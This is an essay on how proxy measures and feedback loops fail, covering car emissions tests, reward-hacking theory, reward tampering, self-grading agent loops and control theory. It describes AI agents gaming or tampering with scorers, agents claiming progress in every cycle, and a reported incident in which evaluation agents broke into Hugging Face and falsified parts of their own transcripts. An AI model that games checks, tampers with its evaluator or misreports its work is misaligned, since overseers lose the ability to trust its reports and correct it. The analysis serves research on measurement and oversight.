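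### Twenty years of car emissions tests

Carmakers in Europe get their official carbon dioxide (CO₂) figures from a laboratory test that runs a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares these figures with fuel use on the road. Here, "the gap" means the percentage by which road emissions exceed official ones.

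The EU adopted mandatory limits in 2009. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year and then fell by about 3% a year, as Tietge, Díaz and colleagues reported in *From Laboratory to Road* (2019). Meanwhile the gap widened. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, give these figures for petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids without a plug:

| Year of registration | Laboratory test | Gap, drivers' fuel logs | Gap, on-board meters |
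|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 4% | – |
| 2016 | Old | about 37% | – |
| 2018 | Old | 30% | – |
| 2018 | New | about 8% | – |
| 2021 | New | about 11% | 18% |
| 2023 | New | about 12% | 19% |

The two rows for 2018 show that most of the old gap came from the test, since drivers didn't change their habits halfway through the year. The gap grew about ninefold in 15 years, whereas a test that was merely too gentle would have produced a large gap from the start. Tietge and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the gap for a model tended to rise sharply when the manufacturer redesigned it, which is when engineers can fit a car to the test. According to the ICCT (2017), the gap also grew in the United States, China and Japan, though faster in the EU.

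Much of this was legal. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* lists margins in the certification procedure as one cause of the gap, alongside driving style and traffic. The old rules let a manufacturer start the test with a fully charged battery, which lowers the official figure without saving the owner any fuel. Other tuning is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher. A system that stops the engine at red lights does save fuel, but it saves more in a test with long periods of idling than on a motorway, so a carmaker with a limited budget may choose it over a change that would save more fuel on the road.

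Volkswagen illegally programmed its diesel cars to run their emission controls fully only when the software detected a laboratory test. The scandal broke in 2015 after an ICCT analysis (Clean Energy Wire, 2024). The case concerned nitrogen oxides, which pollute city air, so it doesn't explain the CO₂ gap. It wasn't tampering in the strict sense, because the laboratory's instruments correctly measured a car that was running cleanly. Testing with a secret new sequence of speeds would expose a car tuned to the old sequence, but a car that detects laboratories could still pass. Hidden software tests have the same weakness if they run in the same environment as the visible ones, because a program might detect that environment.

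It is less clear whether carmakers are now tuning to the new test. An earlier report by Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), also titled *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, put the gap at 14.1% for 2022. The 2026 report has lower figures, partly because it converts fuel to CO₂ differently. Its driver logs also suggest that the gap stopped growing in 2024. The research organisation TNO (2025) found in Dutch fuel-card data that the gap shrank from 2018 to 2022 and then began to grow.

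Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions of new cars fell by 28%, but estimated road emissions fell by only 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and estimated road emissions by 1%. Nearly all of the estimated reduction on the road therefore came from zero-emission cars, and hardly any from better engines, which the test was meant to encourage.

Plug-in hybrids have a far larger gap, 265% for cars registered in 2021 and 401% for 2023, and it can arise without any tuning. The official figure assumes a share of electric driving based on the car's electric range, but drivers use the battery much less than assumed. The EU plans a further correction in 2027. However, electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports a draft proposal in the European Parliament to suspend future corrections.

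### Reward hacking as a contract

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They divide the quality of a piece of work into N dimensions, of which the check covers only K. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, and behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight:

- Checked dimensions: λr + (1 − λ)w
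- Unchecked dimensions: (1 − λ)w

Here w is what the dimension is worth to the owner and r is how much the check rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the check, rather than the owner's aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

Their main theorem is that the agent puts less effort into every unchecked dimension than the owner would choose. Suppose there are two dimensions, each worth 1, and the check covers the first with r = 1. If the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the owner would split the budget equally. With λ = 0.5 the agent spends 80% of it on the checked dimension, and total quality is 5% below the best possible. With λ = 0.9 it spends 99% there, and the loss is 23%.

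The proof is sound if the ideal plan puts some effort into every dimension. If it doesn't, the agent's plan can still match the ideal one, because the owner and the agent may both ignore a dimension that is hardly worth any effort. Wang and Huang are therefore wrong to claim that the two plans must differ in this case.

One of their corollaries has a similar problem, and it fails whenever the check covers only one dimension. It states that a checked dimension gets too little effort if the check rewards it less than it is worth. But with r = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 in the example, the agent spends 69% of its budget on the checked dimension, where the owner wanted 50%. The budget is fixed, so when the unchecked dimension gets less than the owner wanted, the checked one must get more. Wang and Huang themselves treat any check that returns one overall score as covering a single dimension.

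In a second theorem, Wang and Huang argue that as tools are added, tests cover a shrinking share of the interactions between them if testing grows only in proportion to the number of tools. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred tools in 4,950. The argument holds as long as a fixed fraction of the pairs matter, and it resembles Zhao and colleagues' explanation for larger gaps in larger programs. Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion grows, but this assumes that lower coverage always means more distortion. They don't prove that, and the untested interactions might be unimportant.

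The paper also conjectures that a capable enough agent would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that beyond that point extra capability could leave the owner worse off. Both conjectures assume that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, and the mathematical argument for them is incomplete. The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes a good one, in which researchers would give the same model more and more tools and measure quality on the dimensions the check doesn't cover.

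Wang and Huang prove something narrower than their claim that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and not a correctable bug. Every dimension in their model is worth something to the owner, so the agent can neglect useful work but can't switch to worthless work. The model therefore fits the *SpecBench* database whose features didn't work together, but not the fake compiler, which is more like the teacher's drilling in the 60-degree example. The distortion also disappears as λ approaches zero, so better training could in principle correct it.

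### Effort, information and pay

The worker in these models dislikes effort, knows more than her employer about what she did, and responds to money. An AI agent differs from her on all three points, but not all of these differences matter.

An agent's effort is scarce when it has a limit on tokens, turns or money. Work on one requirement then displaces work on another, whether or not the agent dislikes working. But many coding loops end well before any such limit because the tests pass. If one of those loops ends before the agent has worked on security, a larger budget would change nothing unless the owner also changed the stop rule.

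Private information is less of a problem with an AI agent than with a teacher. A school can't watch a teacher all day, but an agent's owner can keep every command and file, rerun the job from the same starting point and compare the results. Reading all of it takes time, though, and an owner with only an afternoon can miss a good deal in a large program. She may then rely on the tests for much the same reason that the school does. Faster inspection would help her more than it would help the school.

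Instructions or training take the place of pay for an AI agent, and Wang and Huang require only that the agent act as if it were maximising their weighted sum. They suggest a test from consumer theory: vary the agent's budget and how much of it each kind of effort uses, then check whether the agent's choices are consistent with any fixed objective. The choices may not be consistent, since a change of wording sharply reduced cheating in the chess task that Phan and colleagues built. λ may therefore depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

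The expression that Baker's worker maximises, b(g·a) − |a|²/2, also describes a training process that raises a score while a penalty holds the model near its starting point. This process moves the model in the direction of g whether or not the model has preferences. For each unit of distance, it gains cos θ of the value that the best direction would give, or half at 60 degrees. The KL penalties that developers use have roughly this form for small changes, if distance is measured in a suitable way. The square in cos²θ is harder to carry over, because it comes from counting effort as a loss, and moving a model away from its starting point is not in itself a loss to the owner. A coding agent whose tests are 60 degrees off should therefore not be expected to achieve a quarter of the ideal result.

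The parts of the theory that concern risk don't apply to AI agents. An employer can reduce gaming by not telling her staff which tasks will count, but she has to pay them more for the uncertainty. A model doesn't have to be paid for uncertainty, so hidden tests have one less drawback for agents than for employees.

Weak incentives are harder to apply to coding agents. A fixed salary works for the teacher because she is willing to teach without a bonus. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent is to show it the test results but let something else decide when the work is finished. This helps only if the model works on security or readability when nobody is scoring them, and some models may not. The biased manager that Chaigneau and colleagues describe may be easier to copy, because a company has to find such a person, while a developer can try to train a model to give more weight than its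 users do to the qualities that tests miss. If that worked, the owner could keep a strict test suite and lose less of those qualities.

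## Checks the agent can influence, and agents that grade themselves

A coding agent can often edit the tests that grade it, because they are files on the computer where it works. In some loops, it also decides whether its own work is finished. It can then raise its score without changing the work. A teacher who drills her pupils for a state test has less control over the result, because she usually can't rewrite the questions or mark the papers.

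### Three paths from an action to a score

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the problem as a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first can influence the second. In simplified form, let s be the state of the work, o(s) the evidence about it that reaches the check, and r the rule that turns this evidence into a score:

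score = r(o(s))

An agent's action can then change the score in three ways:

- action → work → evidence → score
- action → link between work and evidence → evidence → score
- action → scoring rule → score

The owner wants the agent to use only the first path, and the other two are tampering. An agent that writes a false results file breaks the link between the work and the evidence, and one that deletes a failing test changes the rule. Codex did neither when it submitted a fake compiler. The tests ran the program and correctly recorded what it printed, so Codex gamed the check without tampering with it.

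If a diagram shows no path from the agent's action through some quantity to its score, the agent can't raise its score by influencing that quantity, so the diagram rules out that motive for tampering. A path alone doesn't establish a motive, because the agent may not gain from using it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering in a small grid world, where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The owner wants each diamond in the area to add 1 point and each rock to subtract 1. But the agent can flip the sign of either of these weights by stepping on a certain square, so an agent that maximises its score sets both to +1 and pushes in rocks as well as diamonds. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it scores 2, although the owner's weights would give 0. In another version, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It then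 walks to the goal area, where the scoring program counts diamonds that aren't there.

Whether an act is tampering depends on what the owner meant to allow. Turning a camera and taping a picture over its lens both change what it records, but the owner expects the camera to turn. An agent may have good reason to edit a test file if the tests are out of date, so a list of changed files isn't enough to tell whether it tampered with them.

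### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers the extreme case, in which an agent has complete control over its evidence. Its "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. If the world produces an observation e, the agent receives d(e), where d is a program that the agent writes.

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show it the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and h the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box earns at least p, and not using it earns at most ph + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

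p > 1/(2 − h)

An agent that expects 0.9 from honest work has to be 91% sure that the box exists. The threshold is lowest for an agent with an impossible task, which expects nothing from honest work and only has to think that the box is more likely to exist than not.

Ring and Orseau considered three other kinds of agent. A goal-seeking agent makes the box display whatever counts as reaching its goal, and a prediction-seeking agent makes its observations easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has composed itself. These arguments concern idealised planners that no computer could fully run, and most are not formal proofs. A language model may not maximise anything as consistently as these planners do.

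The delusion box shows why a better scoring rule does not prevent tampering. Under any rule, some evidence earns the top score, and an agent that can produce any evidence can produce that evidence. If the owner demands 2,000 passing tests instead of 200, an agent that controls the results file can write 2,000 passes. Better tests did help on the database task in *SpecBench*, because the agent could change its score only by changing the program. If an agent controls only part of the evidence, a stricter rule may also help by making faking harder than doing the work.

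A rule can also escape the argument by taking into account everything the agent did. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed course of action reliably does the job, a rule that rewards only that course removes the gain from false evidence. In the camera example, the agent would earn points only by stepping up, moving right and then stopping. But an owner who knew the exact steps could program them directly. A more practical rule would fail any run whose log shows forbidden changes, as long as the agent can't alter the log. Neither approach works once the agent has replaced the scoring rule, because the old rule can no longer penalise it.

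### Agents with nothing to gain from tampering

Another approach is to design the agent so that it gains nothing by tampering. It could judge every plan by its current scoring rule, so it has no reason to plan to score well under a different one. But it may then protect a faulty rule. In the grid world with changeable weights, the initial rule mistakenly rewards rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. An agent that anticipates the correction walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. Where correction matters most, Everitt and colleagues prefer an agent that plans as if its rule will never change. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the rule and the agent collects diamonds.

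To address the delusion box, Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding an agent according to its beliefs about the world rather than its raw observations. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its lens still knows where the real diamonds are, so the pictures don't raise its reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that this requires an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent without one would have far simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

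The scoring rule also depends on interpreting those beliefs correctly, which is harder. Someone who runs a coding loop has no reliable way to read a language model's beliefs and can't redesign the model. She gets a written report, which may not match what the model computed internally or what the code does.

### A light that showed a command

Evidence can mislead even when nobody cheats. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly to release pressure but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. The plant had added the light as a safety improvement after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

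The command influenced both the valve and the light, but the valve's actual position had no effect on the light. The light was therefore correct whenever the valve obeyed the command, but it couldn't show that the valve had failed to obey. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a valve-position indicator among the root causes of the accident and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

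A direct measurement also misled the operators. They watched the water level in the pressurizer, a vessel connected to the cooling system, and feared that the system was filling up completely. That level did not show whether water still covered the reactor core. They cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 while the core was losing the water that covered it. If they had left the supply alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open.

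An agent's report that a job is done resembles the light. When the agent edits some code and announces that it has fixed the bug, the announcement is based on the edit rather than on how the program behaves, unless the agent has run the program and read the result. Test output that the harness records is better evidence because it measures the program's behaviour, though it may measure the wrong behaviour if the tests cover too little. The judging model behind /goal in Claude Code can rely only on whichever of these the conversation contains.

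The mathematics of the diagrams applies to both cases, because a reading can't respond to something that has no path to it. But the two cases need different remedies. A position sensor would have been enough for the valve, which has no motive to interfere with its sensor, whereas an agent might interfere with any check within its reach.

### A self-grading agent and 54 claims of improvement

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested what happens when the evaluator lacks access to the result. The agent had to edit a website's sign-up pages so that more visitors would sign up. A program simulated the visitors and calculated sign-ups from four features of the site: a clear button, page size, the number of steps and text length. The agent could not access this program and did not know what it rewarded.

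The agent, its tools and its task stayed the same throughout. Park and Choi varied only how the loop decided whether to keep each change:

- Self-verdict: keep the change if the agent has edited something and explains why it is an improvement.
- Strong judge: ask a more capable model, which reads the files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, but never sees the sign-ups.
- Outside measurement: keep the change only if simulated sign-ups rise.

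The judge had instructions to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions. Each arrangement had three runs of six cycles, and rejected changes were undone before the next cycle. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so its claims couldn't be used to tell good changes from bad ones. Sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of the cycles.

| | Self-verdict | Strong judge | Outside measurement |
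|---|---|---|---|
| Changes kept, out of 6 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Share of kept changes that didn't help | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Share of unhelpful changes kept | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of helpful changes kept | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Highest sign-ups reached | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Sign-ups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups, so it improved in every arrangement. The outside measurement was also the standard of success, so the zeros in the last column are true by definition, and the loop that used it could never end below its best result. The other two arrangements give the informative results.

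In one run, the agent graded its own changes and recorded six improvements, although sign-ups fell after the first three cycles. In those cycles, it removed unnecessary steps and wrote a clearer page, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added a line about other customers, an email box and a testimonial. All three sound like standard marketing advice, but each lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91.

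The judge was stricter than the agent, but it still approved a new banner listing benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23, and rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16. It could work out how large a page was, but nothing it read showed how visitors would respond to a larger page. Its percentages correspond to keeping 5 of 8 helpful changes and 4 of 10 unhelpful ones. A judge that kept nine changes at random would do at least that well about a third of the time, so this experiment can't show that the judge was better than chance.

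Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task whose result it could see. The site had to contain a form, an email field and a submit button, use exactly three steps, and have 40 to 80 words of text. The share of kept changes that didn't help fell from 44% to zero. The agent's own verdict still had a 50% error rate, because the agent went on polishing a finished page and claiming progress. So the judge could check the work when it could see the result, but the agent's own verdict was useless in both tasks.

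The outside measurement may also have helped by showing the agent how many sign-ups it had gained or lost. Park and Choi ran three more trials in which the agent learned only whether the loop had kept its change. Sign-ups reached 110.0 on average, close to the earlier 113.0. The benefit probably came mainly from rejecting bad changes, though three trials are too few to rule out some benefit from seeing the numbers.

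### How far to trust the result

Park and Choi, two independent researchers, describe the work as a pilot. They used one agent model, one judge and one simulator, and they chose how the simulated visitors responded to page features. If they had made visitors respond well to testimonials, the judge would presumably have done better. They reply that experts' ideas for real websites often fail too, about two-thirds of the time by some reports. That supports the direction of the result but gives little evidence of its size.

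Park and Choi also changed their definition of the main error. Their draft plan counted only kept changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition none of the three arrangements made any errors on the sign-up task. The final definition also counts kept changes that did harm. This is more sensible, since harmful changes are worse than useless ones, and they disclose the revision. But they had not formally frozen the plan before the experiment, so it carries less weight than a fixed prediction.

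Other cited research suggests that visible evidence helps a judge but may not be enough. In one set of coding tasks, a language-model judge was very good at detecting reward hacking. In another study, no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably caught agents that claimed success after failing, even though a program could verify the outcome.

The experiment grew out of a loop that had run a real web service for about six weeks. That loop rewarded new analysis and accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. After Park and Choi added an outside check on real results, the agent switched from writing analysis to releasing changes. This is a single case without a comparison, so it can't show that the new check caused the switch.

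### The attack on Hugging Face

The agent in the sign-up experiment had no access to its evaluator and, as far as anyone observed, didn't try to get it. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR over six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

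The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the benchmark. They soon found an illegitimate way to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had done it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer, tamper with it or falsify the record of their actions. These efforts led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

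As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not set up the examination that the agents expected. Expecting a stricter check led the agents to fake more rather than do the work honestly, which many of them couldn't have done anyway. This fits the delusion-box argument, including its prediction that an agent with no honest way to score has the most to gain from tampering.

The motive is less certain than the number of agents involved. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the roughly 1,300 long transcripts. They had no record of a small part of the relevant activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so an investigator can't assume that an agent's record of its own actions is accurate.

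### Isolating the check

Isolation is meant to prevent both ways of tampering. The harness can keep a clean copy of the tests that the agent can't modify, run that copy on another machine, and store its own log of the agent's commands. The agent can then affect its score only through the work it submits.

Owners also need to test the isolation, since OpenAI had intended to separate its agents too. Park and Choi placed a secret string beside their simulator. Before each run, they confirmed that their own computer could retrieve the string and the agent could not. After every cycle, they searched the agent's output for the string and never found it. They acknowledge that gaps remain, because the simulator has to read files that the agent writes, and those files might contain instructions aimed at the judging model. Over a long enough run, an agent could also work out the simulator's preferences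 from the sign-up numbers it receives.

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. They would rather remove the agent's motive to tamper, but their methods depend on assumptions about how the agent plans and had not yet been turned into practical training algorithms. For anyone running a loop with an existing model, isolation is the better option, and letting the agent report that a task is impossible would probably help too.

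Isolation does not prevent gaming, since the table of stored outputs would have passed the same visible tests on a separate machine. Preventing gaming requires a better measure of the goal, and the most obvious candidate is the outcome itself.

### Outcomes that are hard or impossible to measure

Some outcomes are easy to observe, such as a program's running time or the number of people who sign up. But real sign-ups vary by chance, and Park and Choi's simulator excluded this variation from its comparisons. Suppose a change raises the sign-up rate from 10% to 10.5%, and the owner shows the old and new pages to 1,000 visitors each. More than a third of the time, the new page will get fewer sign-ups than the old one, and a loop that keeps only measured gains will discard a real improvement. Showing the pages to more visitors makes this less likely but takes longer.

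An outcome can also be a poor proxy for what the owner wants. In one cycle, the agent removed the step in which visitors confirm their email address, and sign-ups rose by 7. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts. The experiment counts the rejection as a mistake, but many owners would agree with the judge.

If the outcome is a person's approval, that person is part of the check, and the owner can't isolate her from the agent's influence as he could isolate a computer. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. Similarly, an agent that writes persuasive reports might earn its owner's approval without doing better work.

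Some goals can't be measured directly when a decision has to be made. Nobody can observe that a program has no undiscovered security holes, or that other programmers will find it easy to change in ten years. The loop's owner has to combine indirect evidence, which is most useful when it comes from different sources. The operators at Three Mile Island had other signs that the valve was open but trusted the light. Asking a second model to read the same transcript adds little if the transcript lacks the relevant facts. For security, hiring someone to attack a copy of the finished program would be more useful, because the result doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. A failed attack would still show only that this attacker found no way in.

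## Corrections that are too strong or too late

Real outcomes, such as new customers or a break-in, can give an owner more information than a test suite, but they take longer to arrive. By then the agent may have changed the program many times, and a correction that was right a week ago may now be wrong. Such delays can make a loop swing back and forth or move ever further from its target, even if every measurement is exact and nobody games the checks, a problem engineers met on steam engines.

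### Engines that hunted

In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a governor, a pair of heavy balls that spin on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. Many governors held an engine's speed steady, but some made the engine "hunt", meaning its speed rose and fell without settling.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out why in his 1868 paper *On Governors*. He studied small disturbances, for which the equations are simple, and asked whether they would grow or die away. A simplified governor shows the idea. Let v be the engine's excess speed and y the distance that the balls have moved outward:

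- dv/dt = −gy
- d²y/dt² + c dy/dt + ky = kv

Here g is the gain, c is the friction in the governor, and k sets how strongly the balls move toward the position that matches the current speed. If we look for disturbances that change as e^(st), we get

s³ + cs² + ks + gk = 0

Maxwell found that when a cubic s³ + As² + Bs + C has positive coefficients, every disturbance dies away if and only if AB > C. For this governor the condition is ck > gk, or c > g.

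So the friction has to exceed the gain. The balls are heavy and take time to follow the engine's speed, so they can still be far out, holding the valve closed, after the engine has slowed down. Friction damps this motion. In this model, which ignores friction in the engine itself, a governor without friction would hunt at any gain.

### How delay lowers the safe gain

The arithmetic is easier if the controller sees an error that is exactly δ steps old. At each step it subtracts β times that old error from the current one:

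e(t+1) = e(t) − βe(t−δ)

With no delay this is the thermostat, which settles for any gain between 0 and 2. To find the limit with a delay, we can look for a gain at which the error swings forever without growing or shrinking. If e(t) = cos θt, the error changes in one step by

−2 sin(θ/2) sin(θt + θ/2)

This has to equal −β cos(θt − θδ). The two waves line up when θ/2 + θδ = π/2, so θ = π/(2δ + 1). Their heights match when β = 2 sin(θ/2), which gives

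β = 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2))

This shows only that the loop can swing steadily at that gain. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) proves that the loop settles at every positive gain below this value and at none above it.

| Delay δ | Gain must be below | Steps per swing at the limit | Largest gain without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 | 0.148 |
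| 5 | 0.285 | 22 | 0.067 |

For long delays the limit is close to π/(2δ + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the safe gain. The limits in the last column assume the error was constant before the controller started. They equal δ^δ/(δ + 1)^(δ + 1) and are much stricter than the limit for settling.

Take a shower in which the water needs two steps to travel from the tap to the person under it. The water leaving the tap is 10 degrees too hot, and at each step she lowers it by half the error she feels. The error at the tap runs

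10, 5, 0, −5, −7.5, −7.5, −5, −1.25, 2.5, 5, 5.6

After two adjustments the water leaving the tap is exactly right. But the water reaching her is still 10 degrees too hot, so she turns it down by another 5. The swings get smaller and she ends up comfortable. If she corrects by 0.8 of the error instead, it runs

10, 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9, 21.5

and keeps growing. Without the delay, the same gain would have given 10, 2, 0.4. A real tap can only get so hot or cold, so the swings would stop growing somewhere, but the equation contains no such limits and can't predict what happens there.

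She could use a smaller gain, move the tap closer, or wait after each adjustment until she feels its effect. Waiting restores the limit of 2, but she then adjusts the tap only a third as often.

### Steps that are too large

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, has the same limit. It repeatedly moves a model's weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. If the surface is a bowl of height Lx²/2, its slope is Lx, and a step of size η gives

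new x = (1 − ηL) × old x

Gradient descent with step size η on a quadratic function with curvature L behaves like the thermostat with a gain of ηL, so it converges only if η is below 2/L. A larger step overshoots the minimum and lands at a higher point on the other side.

With many weights, the steepest direction limits the step size for all of them. Suppose the curvature L is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. At a step size of 0.019, the error in the steep direction swings back and forth but shrinks, while the error in the shallow direction takes about 36 steps to halve. At 0.021, the error in the steep direction grows by 10% a step, while the error in the shallow direction still shrinks. Part of a loop can therefore diverge while the rest improves.

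When several machines train one model, some may calculate the slope from weights that the others have since changed. On the simple bowl, this delay gives the delay equation with β = ηL. If the slopes are five steps old, the largest safe step is about a seventh of what it would be with no delay. The curvature of a real network's error surface varies, so these limits hold only near points where a bowl approximates the surface well.

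### Crops and public spending

Farmers choose how much to plant months before they know the price. In the cobweb model, which the economist Nicholas Kaldor named in 1934, they assume that the last price will hold. Suppose buyers take 180 − 10p tonnes at price p, and farmers grow 8 tonnes for every unit of the last price. The market balances at a price of 10. If a bad harvest pushes the price up to 15, farmers grow 120 tonnes, which they can sell only at 6. They cut back to 48 tonnes, and the price rises to 13.2. The next prices are 7.44 and 12.05, so the swings are getting smaller.

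In general, let buyers cut their purchases by B tonnes when the price rises by 1, and let farmers add D tonnes to the next crop. Then

new deviation = −(D/B) × old deviation

The price settles only if D is smaller than B. This is the same condition as for the thermostat, with a gain of 1 + D/B and a limit of 2. The cobweb belongs to the case without delay because each price in the equation depends only on the one before, although people often attribute the cobweb to the time a crop takes to grow.

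Now suppose farmers respond more strongly to price and grow 12p − 40 tonnes. The balancing price is still 10, but the price goes from 15 to 4, then 17.2, then 1.36. At 1.36 the formula gives a negative crop, so the farmers plant nothing and the price jumps to 18. It then falls to 0.4, returns to 18 and alternates between the two forever. The swings stop growing because the crop can't fall below zero.

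The cobweb is a natural explanation for the regular cycles economists saw in pig prices in the 1920s, but it requires farmers to keep making the same mistake, which is hard to believe. John Muth objected in 1961 that anyone who could forecast better than the farmers in the model could easily make money. Even a little caution changes the result. If farmers move their expectation only halfway toward the latest price, the gain in the unstable example drops from 2.2 to 1.1. If they expected a price of 10 before the bad harvest, prices then run 15, 7, 10.3, 9.97 and soon settle.

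Governments can cause swings too. A. W. Phillips, an engineer who became an economist, studied in 1954 what happens when a government adjusts its spending to hold output at a target. He included a lag, because policy takes time to act, and found that an attempt to steady the economy could make it oscillate. In simplified notation, let y be the gap between output and its target, Y the gap accumulated over time, and p the government's extra spending:

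- dy/dt = a(p − sy)
- dp/dt = b(−kY − p)

Here s is the share of extra income that people don't spend, k is the strength of the policy, and a and b are the speeds at which output and policy respond. These equations lead to a cubic like the governor's, and Maxwell's condition becomes

k < s(as + b)

With s = 0.25, an output lag of three months (a = 4 per year) and a policy lag of six months (b = 2), k has to stay below 0.75. If the government cuts the policy lag to one month, the limit rises to 3.25, so a faster policy can also be stronger.

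The government could respond to the current gap instead of the accumulated one. In this model, that policy never produces growing swings, but if something keeps pushing output down, part of the gap never closes. Phillips considered both policies and a third that responds to how fast the gap is changing, which helps to damp the swings.

### Two programs and a book about flies

A loop can also run away without swinging. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. The other cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

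The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were repricing from each other. Braverman (2011), in *Amazon's $24m book*, quotes Eisen's reconstruction. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Ten rounds raise the price from $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million. This matches the peak of $23,698,655.93, which The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic pricing on Amazon* (2011) dates to 18 April. At that point profnath noticed and stepped in.

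Each rule makes some sense on its own. By pricing just below bordeebook, profnath offered the cheapest new copy. Eisen, whom Lu quoted on a forum, guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order, so it charged more and relied on its better customer ratings.

No pair of factors could have led this loop to a sensible price, because neither rule took account of what the book was worth. If the gain is lowered until the two factors multiply to less than 1, the prices fall toward zero, and if they multiply to exactly 1, the prices stay where they are. A ceiling would at least have stopped the rise. If bordeebook had refused to go above $200, the prices would have settled at $200 and $199.66, though someone would have had to guess the $200 limit.

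### Models that revise their own answers

Several recent papers apply the language of control to models that review and revise their own answers. The basic accounting is simple. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses c for the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects and γ for the share of right answers that it spoils. If a share p of the answers was right beforehand, then

new p = p + (1 − p)c − pγ

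Accuracy therefore rises only if c/γ > p/(1 − p). This condition gets harder to meet as a model improves. When 95% of the answers are already right, revision lowers accuracy if it spoils more than one right answer in 19, even if it corrects every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

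*Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, by Liu and Meng, arrives at the same inequality and calls it a stability threshold, which seems to be the wrong name. The inequality tests whether accuracy is currently below its resting value. If the two rates stay fixed, that value is c/(c + γ), and each round multiplies accuracy's distance from it by 1 − c − γ. Both rates lie between 0 and 1, so this factor lies between −1 and 1 and swings around the resting value can never grow. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, derives a formula of the same form, in which the distance between accuracy and its limit shrinks by a constant factor each round.

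With c = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, for example, accuracy settles at 75%. A model that starts at 50% climbs to 60% and then 66%, while one that starts at 95% drops to 87% and then 82%. Both loops converge, but the second model would have been more accurate without the corrections. Answers can also keep changing after accuracy levels off. At 75%, each round still spoils 7.5% of all the answers and corrects another 7.5%.

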